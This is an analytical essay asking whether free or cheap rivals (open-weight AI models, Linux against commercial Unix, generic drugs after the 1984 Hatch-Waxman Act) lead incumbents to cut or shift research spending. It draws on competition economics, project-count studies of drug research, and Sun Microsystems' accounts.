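# Free alternatives in operating systems, browsers and medicines as precedents for the AI race

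## The question and how past cases can answer it

Some developers of artificial intelligence charge for the use of their models, while others publish models of similar quality that anyone may use for free. An AI model is a program that runs on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets by training the program on large amounts of data. The American companies OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private, so customers can use these closed models only through the developer or its partners. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, whether or not its data and training code are public. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, the maker of Qwen, have published open-weight models. The spread of such models raises the question of whether the leading developers will spend less or more on building better models if good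 ones become free.

The difference in price is already large. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites one software developer's estimate that an hour of AI-assisted coding costs about $10 on a leading American model and less than 50 cents on DeepSeek. One person's estimate is weak evidence about prices in general, but the paper also reports that open models match closed ones on several economically valuable tasks at a small fraction of the cost, and that closed models show no visible tendency to pull ahead. According to the paper, the pressure falls mainly on the model itself rather than on the services a company sells around it. A developer that earns most of its money from the model alone could lose its margin before it finds something else to charge for.

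Open-weight models are too recent for anyone to know how research budgets respond to them over a decade or two, but older markets have a longer record. The Linux operating system, the Firefox and Chromium browsers, Google's Android phone software and cheap copies of medicines all entered markets where an incumbent, a firm already earning money from the product, could lose business. Much of what the incumbents did next is on record, but it is harder to work out how much of it the free or cheap product caused.

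### Commoditization and complements

Suppose several airlines fly to Miami and passengers do not care which one they take. No airline can charge much more than the others, so the fare drops until it barely covers the cost of the flight. Economists call it commoditization when a product becomes interchangeable between suppliers and its price falls towards the cost of supplying it. Cheaper flights bring more people who need a room, so Miami's hotels gain. A hotel room is a complement of a flight, meaning it is worth more when flights are cheap or plentiful.

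Suppose one of the airlines pays to develop an aircraft that halves the journey time. This is frontier investment, which means spending to produce something better than anything now on sale. Spending on servicing the fleet, advertising or copying a rival's seats doesn't count. The question about AI is like asking whether an airline would still pay to develop the faster aircraft when its fares are falling.

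The example of flights and hotel rooms comes from Joel Spolsky, a programmer and former Microsoft product manager. In *Strategy Letter V* (2002), an essay on his website Joel on Software, he set out to explain why large companies were paying programmers to write software that they then gave away. Demand for a product rises when the price of its complements falls, so a firm gains by pushing that price as low as possible. He called the lowest level the commodity price, which arises when many competitors offer indistinguishable goods. His rule was that "smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements."

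IBM published the technical interfaces of its personal computer so that other manufacturers would make cheap parts for it. Microsoft took care not to sell IBM an exclusive licence to the operating system, so it could also license the system to makers of IBM-compatible machines. Competition among these makers made computers cheap, and every computer needed an operating system. By 2002 IBM was spending millions on open-source software, because it was becoming a consulting company and customers buy consulting together with business software.

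Spolsky argued from examples without testing the rule, and he admitted that some of the examples fit it badly. Netscape may have given away its browser to sell server software, but he thought it more likely that its managers had simply gone along with their programmers. Sun Microsystems sold hardware but promoted Java, a programming system that made different manufacturers' hardware interchangeable. Firms that would profit from a cheap complement do not always plan for one, and some commoditize their own product.

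He also warned against taking "free" at face value. Someone has to write and debug the code, and could have spent that time on something else. Users also have to set up the software, retrain and convert their files. A free office suite had not turned Microsoft Office into a commodity, because switching still took effort, whereas a hard drive moved from an IBM computer to a Dell worked at once. Switching costs also matter for AI models. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025, updated 2026) points out that openness makes it cheaper for a company to adapt a model to its own product, but that publicly reusable resources can also make it easier to move to a competing model later. Adaptation is common. Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, counted more than 150,000 published derivatives of Qwen models in August 2026, though this count doesn't show how many paying customers use them.

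*Laws of Tech*, an essay on the website gwern.net, extends Spolsky's argument to AI. Meta, Google and Nvidia earn their money from advertising or hardware and have released many models and datasets, while companies that sell the use of a model directly tend to release less. The essay's cautionary example is Stability AI, which paid for the Stable Diffusion image generators, published them, and then found little demand for its own paid services, while other companies and hobbyists benefited. The essay also argues that commoditizing can create a problem for the firms that do it, because suppliers who earn almost nothing cannot afford to develop new technology. Apple has apparently had to lend large sums to hardware makers to get the materials and manufacturing techniques it wanted.

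### Why research might fall, rise or move

A firm pays for research in the hope of selling the result at a profit, and a free rival can shrink that profit. Economists associate this argument with Joseph Schumpeter, who held in the 1940s that temporary market power is the reward that makes innovation worthwhile. Shapiro (2012) argues in *Competition and Innovation* that if others copy quickly, even a successful innovator earns little, and few firms will try. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, built a model of growth on a similar idea. In their model, the longer a company expects to keep its lead, the more it invests in research (Nobel Prize, *From stagnation to sustained growth*, 2025).

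Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a secure monopolist has little reason to innovate, because a new product would mostly replace profits that the monopolist already earns. A free rival takes away those profits whether or not the monopolist innovates, so a better product may be the only way to earn any. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, call this "escaping competition" and expect it to be strongest where rivals have similar technology. A firm that has already fallen behind tends to give up, because it earns little and fiercer competition mainly reduces what it could earn by catching up.

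The two arguments fit together if a firm's incentive to develop a new product is the profit it would make with the product minus the profit it would make without it. Suppose an incumbent earns a profit of 100 a year and could earn 130 with a better product, for which the research costs 25 a year. The gain is 30, so the research just pays. Then a free rival appears and cuts the profit on the existing product to 40. If the better product would still earn 130, the gain rises to 90, and the incumbent has a strong reason to hurry. If a free copy of the better product would soon follow and hold its profit to 55, the gain is only 15, and the incumbent stops the research. The free rival does the same damage to the existing business in both cases, so the incumbent's decision depends on how long the better product would stay ahead of free alternatives.

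So theory alone cannot settle the matter, and the statistical evidence is mixed. Aghion and colleagues followed 311 firms listed in London from 1973 to 1994. They measured competition by how thin profit margins were in each industry, and innovation by patents, weighted by how often they were cited. Innovation rose with competition until margins were down to about 5% of sales, then fell as competition increased further. The same curve appeared when they used changes in competition caused by government policy, such as privatizations. Measuring innovation by research spending gave a similar curve, but the sample was smaller and the result was not statistically significant. Griffith and Van Reenen (2021), in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, reviewed the later studies, some of which contradict the curve, and judged that the relationship is on average more positive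 than negative. That average covers competition between firms that all charge for their products, which is different from competing with a rival that charges nothing.

A company may also move its research to another product. If it sees no future profit in browsers, it may reassign its browser engineers to phone software, so its total research stays level while work on browsers stops. Griffith and Van Reenen describe a related mechanism in manufacturing. Firms in twelve European countries that faced more competition from Chinese imports cut jobs but took out more patents, and one explanation is that they reassigned displaced skilled staff to innovation. A study of American firms found that patents fell instead, so redeployment has to be checked case by case.

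### Four questions for each case

Cases as different as a heart drug and a web browser need the same questions if anyone is to compare them.

1. What became free, and who paid for it?
2. What did the incumbents spend on research before and after, in money, as a share of sales and by field?
3. What else changed at the time?
4. Did the best available product improve faster?

Who pays for a free product affects how long it can last. A company that earns its money from a complementary product can keep improving the free one for years, and may do frontier work of its own. A project that depends on volunteers has to compete for their time with every other volunteer project.

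All three measures of spending are needed because any one alone can mislead. Analysts most readily quote R&D intensity, which is research and development spending divided by sales, but it can rise while research shrinks. Suppose an incumbent's sales fall from 100 to 50 after a free rival appears, and it cuts research spending from 10 to 8. Its R&D intensity rises from 10% to 16%, although it spends a fifth less on research. Intensity can also fall while research grows. If sales double to 200 and research spending rises by half, from 10 to 15, intensity drops to 7.5%. The amount spent is a better guide to how much research a company does, but a company total doesn't show whether money has moved from one field to another, or how much goes to frontier investment rather than routine upkeep. For older cases, the figures may not exist. Griffith and Van Reenen note that even listed British companies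 generally did not report research spending before 1990, and that reporting by unlisted American companies remains poor.

Survivorship is a further problem. Firms that close drop out of the figures, so the average describes only the firms that survived. Suppose three incumbents each spend 10 on research. A free product arrives, two of them close, and the third raises its spending to 14. Average spending per firm has risen by 40%, while the industry's total has fallen from 30 to 14. Closures are common enough for this to matter, since more than a tenth of American companies go out of business every year, according to the Nobel Prize background paper. Even the careful study by Aghion and colleagues excluded firms that had gone through large mergers or had missing data, and a free rival can easily push a weakened company into a merger. The remedy is to list the incumbents on the day the free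 product appears and follow all of them, including those that closed or were sold.

A before-and-after comparison also mixes the effect of the free product with the effects of everything else that happened in those years, such as a recession, a lawsuit or a new kind of computer. Cause and effect may even be reversed, since a free rival is more likely to appear when an incumbent has stopped improving its product. Aghion and colleagues could use the dates of policy changes to separate the effect of competition from other influences. A single historical case rarely allows this, and the best substitute is usually a comparison with a similar firm or field that the free product did not affect.

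The last item is on the list because research spending is an input, and because incumbents are not the only source of progress. Griffith and Van Reenen cite a study of the world car industry which found that existing firms innovated less after new firms entered, while the industry as a whole innovated more. Another study found that incumbents in the hard disk drive industry innovated less than newcomers between 1981 and 1998 because they did not want to undercut their own products. Anyone who looked only at the incumbents in such an industry could conclude that progress had slowed when it had not.

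### Races and large budgets

An AI race is a competition in which developers or states speed up work on more capable AI because they fear a rival will get there first. A large research budget therefore does not prove that a developer or state is racing. The distinction matters for safety because a developer in a hurry has less time to test what it has built.

The case of Intel, the processor maker, gives a plausible reason why a firm without a close rival might keep spending heavily. Griffith and Van Reenen report an economic model in which Intel's innovation would have been about 4% higher without its smaller competitor, AMD. Processors last for years, so a monopolist can keep selling them only if it offers owners something better than what they have. The estimate depends on a model of a market that never existed, and in the same model buyers were better off with AMD present because prices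 were lower.

Griffith and Van Reenen also describe a different model, from 1976, in which firms race for a single patent. Each firm weighs the extra cost of working faster against the risk that another will get the patent first. More rivals raise that risk, which makes every firm work faster, until there are so many rivals that the chance of winning is too small to justify the cost. An established leader has an extra reason to race. Two firms that share a market usually earn less in total than one firm alone, so the leader stands to lose more from a newcomer's success than the newcomer stands to gain, and will pay more to get the patent first.

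Annual accounts do not show which of these motives a firm had, because a doubled budget looks the same whether the firm fears a rival or expects a larger market. Timing is better evidence, such as whether the firm brought a launch forward when it learned of a rival's plans, or cut testing short to meet the new date.

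## Generic drugs after 1984 and where drug research moved

The company that develops a medicine and first brings it to market, called the originator, must show in clinical trials that it is safe and effective. A generic is a copy of a chemical medicine, and regulators approve it if there is proof that the body absorbs it as it does the original. Generics still cost money, but when many companies make the same one, its price can fall to a few per cent of the original's. Generics now fill about nine in ten American prescriptions. Commercial databases record drug projects and sales by company, field and year, so economists can follow generics' effect on research in more detail than company accounts allow.

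### The bargain of 1984

Until 1984, a company had to run its own clinical trials to sell a copy of an existing drug in the United States. The outcome was hardly in doubt, but the trials took time, and a low-priced copy could not earn back their cost. *Starving (or Fattening) the Golden Goose?* (Branstetter, Chatterjee and Higgins, 2014) cites an estimate that more than 150 off-patent medicines still had no generic competitor. Congress then passed the Drug Price Competition and Patent Term Restoration Act, or Hatch-Waxman Act, which made copying much cheaper and gave the original drugs' makers longer patents in return.

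A company applying to sell a new drug must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American medicines regulator, which patents cover it. The FDA lists these patents in a register called the Orange Book. Approval starts five years of data exclusivity, during which the FDA may not approve any generic version, regardless of the status of the patents. Drugs for rare diseases get seven years, and new formulations of existing drugs get three.

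The Act also restores some of the patent time that the originator lost while waiting for approval. The extension cannot exceed five years, and it cannot give the drug more than 14 years of patent life after approval. A drug with eight years of patent left at approval could therefore gain up to five more, while one with 12 years left could gain at most two.

A generic maker no longer needs full clinical trials. It files a shortened application showing bioequivalence, which means that the active ingredient enters the bloodstream in much the same way as the original's. It must also declare its position on the patents by choosing one of four options in the Act. Under Paragraphs I to III, it certifies that the originator has filed no patent, that the patent has expired, or that it will wait for the patent to expire. Under Paragraph IV, it claims that the patent is invalid or that its copy does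 not infringe it. It can file this challenge up to a year before data exclusivity ends, but the FDA cannot act on it until the exclusivity is over.

A generic maker that brings a Paragraph IV challenge usually faces a lawsuit, and every other generic maker benefits if the patent is struck down. The Act therefore rewards a successful challenger with 180 days in which its only competitor is the originator. Companies made little use of this at first, but the number of challenges rose from one in 1994 to 44 in 2007 and 230 in 2010. By the end of the 2000s, challenges accounted for more than 40% of generic entry. Branstetter and colleagues attribute the growth to court decisions, changes in FDA policy and a 2003 Medicare law.

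Buyers of the original drug paid for its discovery while the patent lasted. The generic maker has to cover its own costs from a very low price, without a sponsor that funds it to help sell another product. A generic contains the same active ingredient as the original, so it is not a medical advance, and someone else has to develop better medicines.

The law largely determines how long a better medicine stays ahead of cheap copies. A new chemical medicine gets five years without a copy, and its patents can keep copies out for longer. The 1984 Act both let copies in and lengthened patents, which makes that year a poor date for a before-and-after comparison, since either change could explain a later shift in research spending.

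### Prices and market share

A generic drug's price depends heavily on how many companies make it. In the FDA report *Generic Competition and Drug Prices*, Conrad and Lutter (2019) examined 181 products whose first generic arrived between 2015 and 2017. They compared the generic price with the brand-name drug's price in the three months before the first generic arrived, using both the prices manufacturers received and the prices on pharmacies' invoices.

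| Generic producers | Median fall, manufacturers' prices | Median fall, pharmacy invoices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 30% |
| 2 | 54% | 44% |
| 3 | 68% | 55% |
| 4 | 79% | 73% |
| 5 | 86% | 85% |
| 6 | 94% | 90% |
| 10 or more | 99% | 98% |

Many medicines never have enough generic producers to reach the lower rows of the table. In 61% of the monthly observations, only one or two companies made the generic. The figures exclude hospital sales and the rebates that brand-name manufacturers pay to insurers and their agents, so they may overstate the price gap between brand-name and generic drugs.

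ASPE's *Analysis of New Generic Markets* (2025), from the planning office of the US health department, reports smaller price falls than the FDA medians. It covers 446 drugs sold through Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans. Prices fell by about 20% with three competitors, and by 70% to 80% with ten or more, three years after the first generic. Part of the difference probably comes from the method. ASPE tracked each drug's price as competitors arrived, while the FDA medians compare different drugs, and those that attract ten producers tend to have large markets.

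It is hard to tell from prices whether competition has become fiercer since the 1980s. ASPE lists several studies of data from the 1980s and early 1990s, and their estimates for markets with many sellers range from about 30% to 83%. That range is so wide that differences in method could hide any trend. In ASPE's own data, the effect of an extra competitor was stable from 2007 to 2019.

The growth in generics' market share is much clearer. Generics made up 43% of American prescriptions in 1996, 53% in 2002, 72% in 2008 and 88% in 2014. ASPE puts the share at 91% for 2022. Growth was slow at first, partly because a scandal at the FDA around 1990 delayed applications and partly because brand-name drugmakers were launching an unusual number of successful new drugs. Even so, generics saved Americans $8 billion to $10 billion in 1994, according to a Congressional Budget Office estimate cited in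 BioCentury's *Generics' impact on value of R&D* (1998).

### Counting projects, market by market

Drug companies do not publish their research spending by type of medicine, so outsiders cannot see directly whether money has moved. Branstetter, Chatterjee and Higgins counted projects instead. They revised their 2014 working paper in April 2022 as *Generic Competition and the Incentives for Early-Stage Pharmaceutical Innovation*, and *Research Policy* published it that year.

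The study covers 178 firms and 126 therapeutic markets in the United States from 1998 to 2010. A market is a class of medicines, such as diuretics, beta blockers or cholesterol-lowering drugs. For each firm, market and year, the economists counted the new compounds that entered preclinical testing, which comes before any human trial, or Phase 1, the first small human trials. They counted each compound once, in the year it first appeared. They counted compounds rather than patents because a company often files a patent long before anyone knows whether the compound is useful. They chose early-stage compounds because a firm can drop one cheaply, but has already spent a great deal by the later trials.

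Generics discourage these projects because a new drug has to compete with cheap copies of older drugs, even though its own patents and data exclusivity keep anyone from copying it for years. Suppose three companies sell different medicines for high blood pressure, and one of the medicines gets a generic version. Insurers can offer patients on the other two a lower charge if they switch, and doctors will often agree. All three companies lose sales, and a fourth company will win many patients only if its new drug is clearly better than the very cheap generic.

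Branstetter and colleagues measured the pressure on a firm $i$ in a market $j$ by the quantity of generics sold there, as a share of generics plus the firm's own branded sales:

$$G_{ij} = \frac{\text{generic sales}_j}{\text{generic sales}_j + \text{branded sales}_{ij}}$$

They then estimated how the number of new projects varied with this share in the previous year. They controlled for lasting differences between firms and for anything that affected a broad class of medicines as a whole in a given year. They also controlled for the average price in the market, the firm's size, its recent launches and failures, its late-stage projects, and the amount of relevant science, which they measured using 6.5 million journal articles weighted by citations.

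In the main estimate, 10% more generic competition in a market is associated with a firm starting 6.74% fewer early-stage projects there. The 10% is relative, so it would raise the average generic share from 54% to about 59%. The average firm started 0.41 projects a year in each market, so across 100 pairs of firm and market, the number of new projects would fall from 41 a year to about 38.

The estimate has changed between versions. The 2014 version gave 7.9% for all projects and 4.6% for medicines that were the first of their kind. A 2017 draft, still titled *Starving (or Fattening) the Golden Goose*, gave about 8% and 6%. The revised figures are 6.74% and 5.99%. On the latest figures, firms cut back on original medicines almost as much as on variations of existing ones, so the study is relevant to frontier investment and not only to minor reformulations.

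### Is it the generics?

A firm whose research has gone badly will start fewer projects. Some years later, its old drugs will lose their patents with nothing to replace them, and the generic share in its markets will rise. A higher generic share would then coincide with fewer new projects even if generics had no effect on research. The controls for past launches and failures address part of this problem, but nobody can directly observe the quality of a research team.

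Branstetter and colleagues also used instrumental variables. An instrument is something that changes the suspected cause and can affect the outcome only through that cause. Their instruments were the number of Paragraph IV challenges against the firm's products in a market and the number of first court rulings there in favour of the challenger. Judges, regulators and Congress had made challenges more attractive across the industry, so part of the increase in generics was unrelated to how well a particular firm's research was going. With these instruments, 10% more generic competition reduced early-stage projects by 12.5% in one version and 13.9% in another.

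Those larger numbers call for caution because the margin of error is wide and the second estimate is significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than economists normally require. Generic makers also choose which patents to challenge. If they pick patents that are weak because the research behind them was weak, the original problem returns. The economists answer that generic makers challenged patents on drugs with small sales as well as best-sellers, but this doesn't show whether the patents they chose were weak.

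The estimated fall is only 3.3% with a simple linear model, and about 4% after allowing for everything that changed in each of the 126 markets in each year. Across all the methods, the estimates range from a fall of about 3% to 14%, so the headline figure of 6% to 7% is less exact than it looks.

The placebo tests, which apply the same method where no effect should appear, are more persuasive. Firms rarely abandon a drug in Phase 2 or Phase 3, the larger trials, just because the market has become crowded, and the study found no link between generics and the number of projects at those stages. Generics should also matter less in the markets for epilepsy, depression and psychosis drugs, because doctors are reluctant to switch a patient who is doing well on a particular drug. The estimated effect in those markets was small and not statistically significant. They supply only 1,577 of the 29,514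 observations, so the test could have missed a small effect, but an effect as large as the one in the full sample would fall outside the margin of error. Poor research in general would not produce this pattern, which fits the explanation that generics discourage new projects where patients can easily switch to them.

The economists also added up the projects of all firms in each market. Across a whole market, 10% more generic competition was associated with 1.1% fewer projects, again significant only at the 10% level. This drop is smaller than the one for single firms, but much of the difference arises because the average generic share is 12% in the market totals and 54% in the single-firm data. A 10% increase is therefore about one percentage point for a market and about five for a firm. Per percentage point, the coefficients imply about 1.0% fewer projects for a market and 1.2% fewer for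 a firm. The market estimate is too imprecise to show whether rivals made up any of the loss.

### Who cut back, and the move to biologics

Branstetter and colleagues ranked firms by how many products they had recently launched in a market. Generics had almost no effect on new projects at firms in the top quarter. Firms with fewer recent launches accounted for nearly all of the decline in new projects in that market.

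Aghion and colleagues' work on competition would predict this split. A strong research team can expect to produce a drug good enough to sell against a cheap generic, but a company with a weak team can't expect that and can put the money to better use elsewhere. If the projects that firms dropped were the least likely to succeed, counting projects overstates the loss of future medicines. But a firm that has launched several drugs may not have the best ideas for the next one.

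Firms also shifted toward biologics, medicines that come from living cells and have much larger and more complicated molecules than chemical drugs. As generic competition rose in a market, biologics made up a larger share of the new projects there. The reason could be partly legal. Neither the Hatch-Waxman Act's short approval route nor Paragraph IV applied to biologics. A company that wanted to copy one had to run full trials, as generic makers had before 1984.

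Congress created a legal route for biosimilars, the approved copies of biologics, in the Affordable Care Act of 2010. The FDA took until 2013 to complete the rules, and no biosimilar was on sale in the United States until 2015. The originator of a successful biologic could therefore expect to face no cheap copies throughout the period of the study. Biologics still have much of this advantage, because they get 12 years of data exclusivity, compared with five for chemical drugs, and a biosimilar generally needs some clinical trials. Even in Europe, which has had biosimilars for longer, they have arrived later and less often than generics, and at smaller discounts.

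Within a typical market, biologic projects replaced only a small part of the chemical projects that firms dropped. Branstetter and colleagues estimated the two kinds separately and found that more generic competition was associated with fewer chemical projects and more biologic ones, but the fall in chemical projects was more than ten times the rise in biologic ones. In the three broad classes with the most biologic research, the rise was more than a third of the fall in one version of the estimate and too uncertain to rely on in the other.

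Biology was also advancing quickly in those years, which would have drawn companies towards biologics even without the law. The study's measure of scientific opportunity cannot separate biologic research from chemical research. It can account for progress that affected every firm in a market, but not for some firms being better placed to use the new science. The law probably explains part of the move to biologics, but the estimates do not show how much.

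Generics put pressure on chemical drugs in crowded markets, but firms could move their research to diseases with few treatments, or to biologics in general, which still offered years of sales without a cheap competitor. In an industry where cheap copies reached every product equally fast, firms would have no such alternative and might respond quite differently.

### What happened to total research

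The number of new compounds in early development rose between 1998 and 2010, while generics were taking over most of the market. Branstetter and colleagues infer that extra projects in other markets more than made up for the decline in markets with many generics. But the rise does not show what the total would have been without generics.

Take two markets in the same broad class of medicine, with 50 new projects a year in each. Generics then arrive in market A but not in market B. Here are three things that could happen:

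| | Projects in A | Projects in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms move five projects from A to B | 45 | 55 | 100 |
| Firms cancel ten projects in A | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| Firms keep A as it was and add ten projects in B | 50 | 60 | 110 |

In all three cases, market A ends up ten projects behind market B, but total research stays level in one, falls in another and rises in the third. The study's main estimate is based on such gaps because it excludes any change that affects a whole class in a given year. It is good evidence that research shifted away from markets with many generics relative to other markets, but it does not show whether total research stayed level, fell or rose. Even the fall in market A is uncertain, because a project that moves from A to B widens the gap by two.

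ITIF's *Can Competition Hurt Innovation?* (2015), a commentary from a Washington think tank, says the 2014 version of the study "conclusively" shows that generic competition limits innovation, though it adds that other fields could gain if companies move their spending there. The evidence is conclusive only for the comparison between markets. The study reports a rise in innovation as a whole but cannot show whether generics made that rise smaller or larger.

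Economic theory alone does not settle whether generics increase or reduce drug research. Generics shorten the period in which a successful drug earns high profits, which lowers the reward for developing one. The Congressional Budget Office's *How Increased Competition from Generic Drugs Has Affected Prices and Returns* (1998) treats this as the main effect. It also describes a small effect in the other direction. Once generics have taken the sales of an old best-seller, its maker has less to lose by launching a replacement, which is Arrow's argument applied to medicines. To weigh the two effects, economists need studies of how total research changes with expected profit, and of what companies do when a major drug loses its sales to generics.

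The sample is also limited to firms with at least one approved product and at least one early-stage project, which leaves out many small research companies. If a small company licensed a compound to a larger firm early on, the study counts it under the larger firm, but it misses projects that stayed with the small company. Branstetter and colleagues expect that including these companies would strengthen the finding on biologics, because many of them specialized in that field. Project counts also don't measure spending, which can rise while the number of projects holds steady, because ten projects on a poorly understood disease may cost far more than ten in a familiar field.

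More early projects did not quickly lead to more new medicines either. Approvals of new drugs in the United States peaked in 1996 and dropped sharply in the early 2000s, even as research spending kept growing. Branstetter and colleagues do not think generics caused the drop, but they cite Pammolli, Magazzini and Riccaboni (2011), who argue that research productivity fell partly because companies had moved into diseases without good treatments, where projects fail more often. If generics pushed companies toward those diseases, they may have lowered the share of projects that succeeded while still directing research to where a success would help patients most.

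The economists leave open whether the move was good for patients. A new medicine for a disease with no treatment is probably worth more than another one for a disease with ten cheap treatments. But companies may have given up on chemical drugs too early. Many people in the industry believe that hundreds of existing chemical compounds have undiscovered medical uses. The patents on them expired long ago, so a company that paid for trials to establish a new use could not stop others from selling the same compound.

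## Linux and the makers of commercial Unix, 1991–2010

Drug companies could move their research to biologics, which the law protected from cheap copies for longer. The companies that sold the Unix operating system had no similarly protected market to move to. Copyright stopped others from copying their code, but anyone could write a new system that worked in much the same way. From 1991, a growing group of programmers wrote such a system, Linux, and gave it away. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has since cited this history as a precedent for open AI models.

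### An operating system that sold hardware

An operating system is the software that controls a computer's hardware and lets other programs use it. AT&T developed Unix around 1970 and at first licensed it to universities for a small fee. Computer makers later built their own commercial versions, including Sun Microsystems' Solaris, IBM's AIX, HP's HP-UX and Silicon Graphics' (SGI) IRIX. Each version ran mainly or only on processors its maker had designed. A program written for Solaris had to be adapted to run on AIX, so a customer who outgrew a Sun machine had a good reason to buy a bigger one from Sun.

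The makers of commercial Unix earned most of their money from the machines that ran it. Network Computing's *What's Left Of Unix?* (2006) cites estimates by the research firm IDC that customers spent just over $2 billion on Unix licences and maintenance in all of 2004. Sales of Unix servers, the shared computers that run databases and websites, came to $3.9 billion in the third quarter of 2005 alone. Sun counted Solaris as part of the computer systems it sold and did not list it separately in its accounts.

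Unix was a complement to the hardware it ran on. A free operating system that ran only on Sun's processors would have done Sun little harm and might have helped it sell more servers. Linux was a threat because it ran on standard machines that any manufacturer could build.

### How Linux broke the tie, and who paid for it

Linus Torvalds, a student in Helsinki, released the first version of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, in 1991. Programmers combined it with tools from GNU, a free-software project that Richard Stallman had started at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Torvalds wrote the kernel for a personal computer with an Intel processor. Intel and AMD produced huge numbers of compatible processors, and Dell and many others competed to build computers around them. As these processors became faster, they could handle more of the work that Unix servers did. Linux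 let customers use them and keep a Unix-like system.

Switching to Linux could save a customer a lot of money. Rubens (2010), in *Is Sun Rowing Upstream Without a Paddle?*, quotes a technology manager who was paying about $70,000 a year to maintain two Sun servers. He replaced them with two Dell machines running Linux, which were 30% faster and cost less than $1,700 a year to maintain. Another customer found Linux on Intel processors 90% cheaper and three times as fast. Both accounts come from customers who had already switched, so they probably overstate what a typical customer would have saved.

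Some customers moved only part of their work to Linux. In 2003 the online retailer Overstock replaced an HP Unix server with four Dell machines running Linux, but kept its accounts on IBM's AIX. Ohio Savings Bank kept HP-UX only for programs that had no Linux version. Network Computing reports that the bank expected to save a further $80,000 to $100,000 a year by ending some of its remaining HP maintenance contracts.

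Volunteers did much of the early work on Linux, but companies increasingly paid engineers to improve it. The kernel's licence lets anyone use and change the code, and requires a company that distributes a modified version to publish its changes under the same terms. IBM and HP can therefore use each other's improvements. eWeek's *Linux Casts Shadow Over Sun* (2003) reports that IBM's engineers submitted changes in the same way as everyone else instead of creating their own Linux, and that maintainers outside IBM regularly accepted them. IBM gained because every version of Linux then ran well on its hardware.

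Shared development makes research budgets harder to interpret. Suppose five companies spend $200 million a year each on their own operating systems, or $1 billion in total, and $150 million of each budget goes on features that all five need. If they build those features once and share them, they spend $150 million on them and $50 million each on everything else, or $400 million in total. Spending falls by 60%, but customers get the same improvements. A fall in Unix research after Linux arrived would therefore not prove that progress had slowed. A weakness of sharing is that each company is tempted to leave the common work to the others.

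### IBM, HP and SGI

IBM announced in late 2000 that it would spend about $1 billion on Linux in 2001. Sun spent about $2 billion on all its research in the year to June 2001. The two figures measure different things, since spending on Linux can include marketing and services as well as programming. The pledge suited IBM's consulting business, and a free operating system also made its servers more attractive.

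IBM kept developing AIX. In December 2005 it announced a centre in Austin, Texas, where its leading Unix programmers and processor designers would speed up that work, at a cost of $200 million over two years. Network Computing points out that much of this sum was for existing staff and equipment, so the amount of new money is unclear. When the magazine asked for annual AIX research spending, IBM's Karl Freund replied, "We don't roll the numbers that way." He also ruled out publishing the AIX code, because Linux was IBM's open-source strategy.

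HP also sold Linux and Unix side by side. Both companies installed cheap Linux servers for customers and hoped to sell them Unix machines when they needed more power. But HP had moved HP-UX to Itanium, a processor it developed with Intel, and too few programs ran on it. The head of HP's business-critical servers called the supply of programs his top priority. HP's total research budget is a poor measure of its spending on Unix because the company also made printers and personal computers.

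SGI, the smallest of the four, specialized in graphics workstations and supercomputers. It was already selling supercomputers that ran Linux when it filed for bankruptcy protection in May 2006, and it stopped making machines for IRIX at the end of that year. Cheap graphics cards for personal computers had also taken much of its workstation business, so its failure is poor evidence of how Linux alone affected Unix makers. Any average of Unix makers' research spending after 2006 excludes SGI.

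### Sun's changing plans

Sun had more to lose than IBM or HP because it depended on its own servers and had traditionally sold at the lower end of the Unix market, where Linux on cheap machines was strongest. Its first large move was to buy Cobalt Networks, which made small Linux servers, in December 2000. Less than two years later, it wrote off about $1.56 billion of the value it had assigned to Cobalt, according to Sun Microsystems' *Form 10-K* (2003), its annual report to the American securities regulator.

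Sun also launched its own version of Linux. In March 2002 one of its vice presidents promised a Linux offering much more attractive than that of Red Hat, the leading seller of Linux support. A year later Sun dropped Sun Linux, and another executive described it as Red Hat's version with a few minor changes. Sun had also cancelled Solaris for Intel-type machines and then brought it back.

Sun continued to develop Solaris during this period. Solaris 10, released in 2005, included DTrace, a tool that lets engineers examine what programs are doing without stopping the system. Sun then added ZFS, a file system that manages many disks together and checks stored data for corruption. Linux had no equivalent of either when they appeared.

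In 2005 Sun also published most of the Solaris code as OpenSolaris and let customers use Solaris without a licence fee. It still planned to earn money from servers, other software and support contracts, which it priced at or below Red Hat's. By late 2005 Solaris 10 had about 3.5 million downloads, two-thirds of them for Intel-type machines. North Dakota's state government had planned to move its Oracle database from Solaris to Linux, but stopped after Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, endorsed Solaris.

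The downloads did not bring lasting growth. Sun Microsystems' *Form 10-K* (2009) shows that server sales fell from $6.5 billion in fiscal year 2007 to $6.3 billion in 2008 and $4.8 billion in 2009. Sun attributed the poor 2009 results to the recession, stronger competition, delayed purchases and uncertainty about its own future. Oracle agreed in April 2009 to buy the company for $9.50 a share, about $7 billion, and completed the purchase in January 2010.

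### What Sun spent on research

The table's figures come from the 2003 and 2009 annual reports, except those for 2004, which come from Sun Microsystems' *Form 10-K* (2005). Sun's fiscal year ended in June, so 2001 means July 2000 to June 2001.

| Fiscal year | Revenue ($ million) | R&D spending ($ million) | R&D intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 11,806 | 1,280 | 10.8% |
| 2000 | 15,721 | 1,630 | 10.4% |
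| 2001 | 18,250 | 2,016 | 11.0% |
| 2002 | 12,496 | 1,832 | 14.7% |
| 2003 | 11,434 | 1,837 | 16.1% |
| 2004 | 11,185 | 1,926 | 17.2% |
| 2005 | 11,070 | 1,785 | 16.1% |
| 2006 | 13,068 | 2,046 | 15.7% |
| 2007 | 13,873 | 2,008 | 14.5% |
| 2008 | 13,880 | 1,834 | 13.2% |
| 2009 | 11,449 | 1,648 | 14.4% |

Sun's spending on research and development rose from 11.0% of revenue in 2001 to 17.2% in 2004 because its revenue fell by 39%. The spending itself fell by about 4%, so the higher share does not mean that Sun increased its research spending to compete with Linux.

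Sun expanded its research budget during the boom and chose to keep it roughly level when sales fell sharply. In 2005 it earned 6% less revenue than in 1999 but spent 39% more on research, before adjusting for inflation. Between 2001 and 2005 it cut selling and administrative costs by 34% and research by only 11%. Only about 500 of the roughly 3,400 employees it laid off in fiscal 2002 were engineers.

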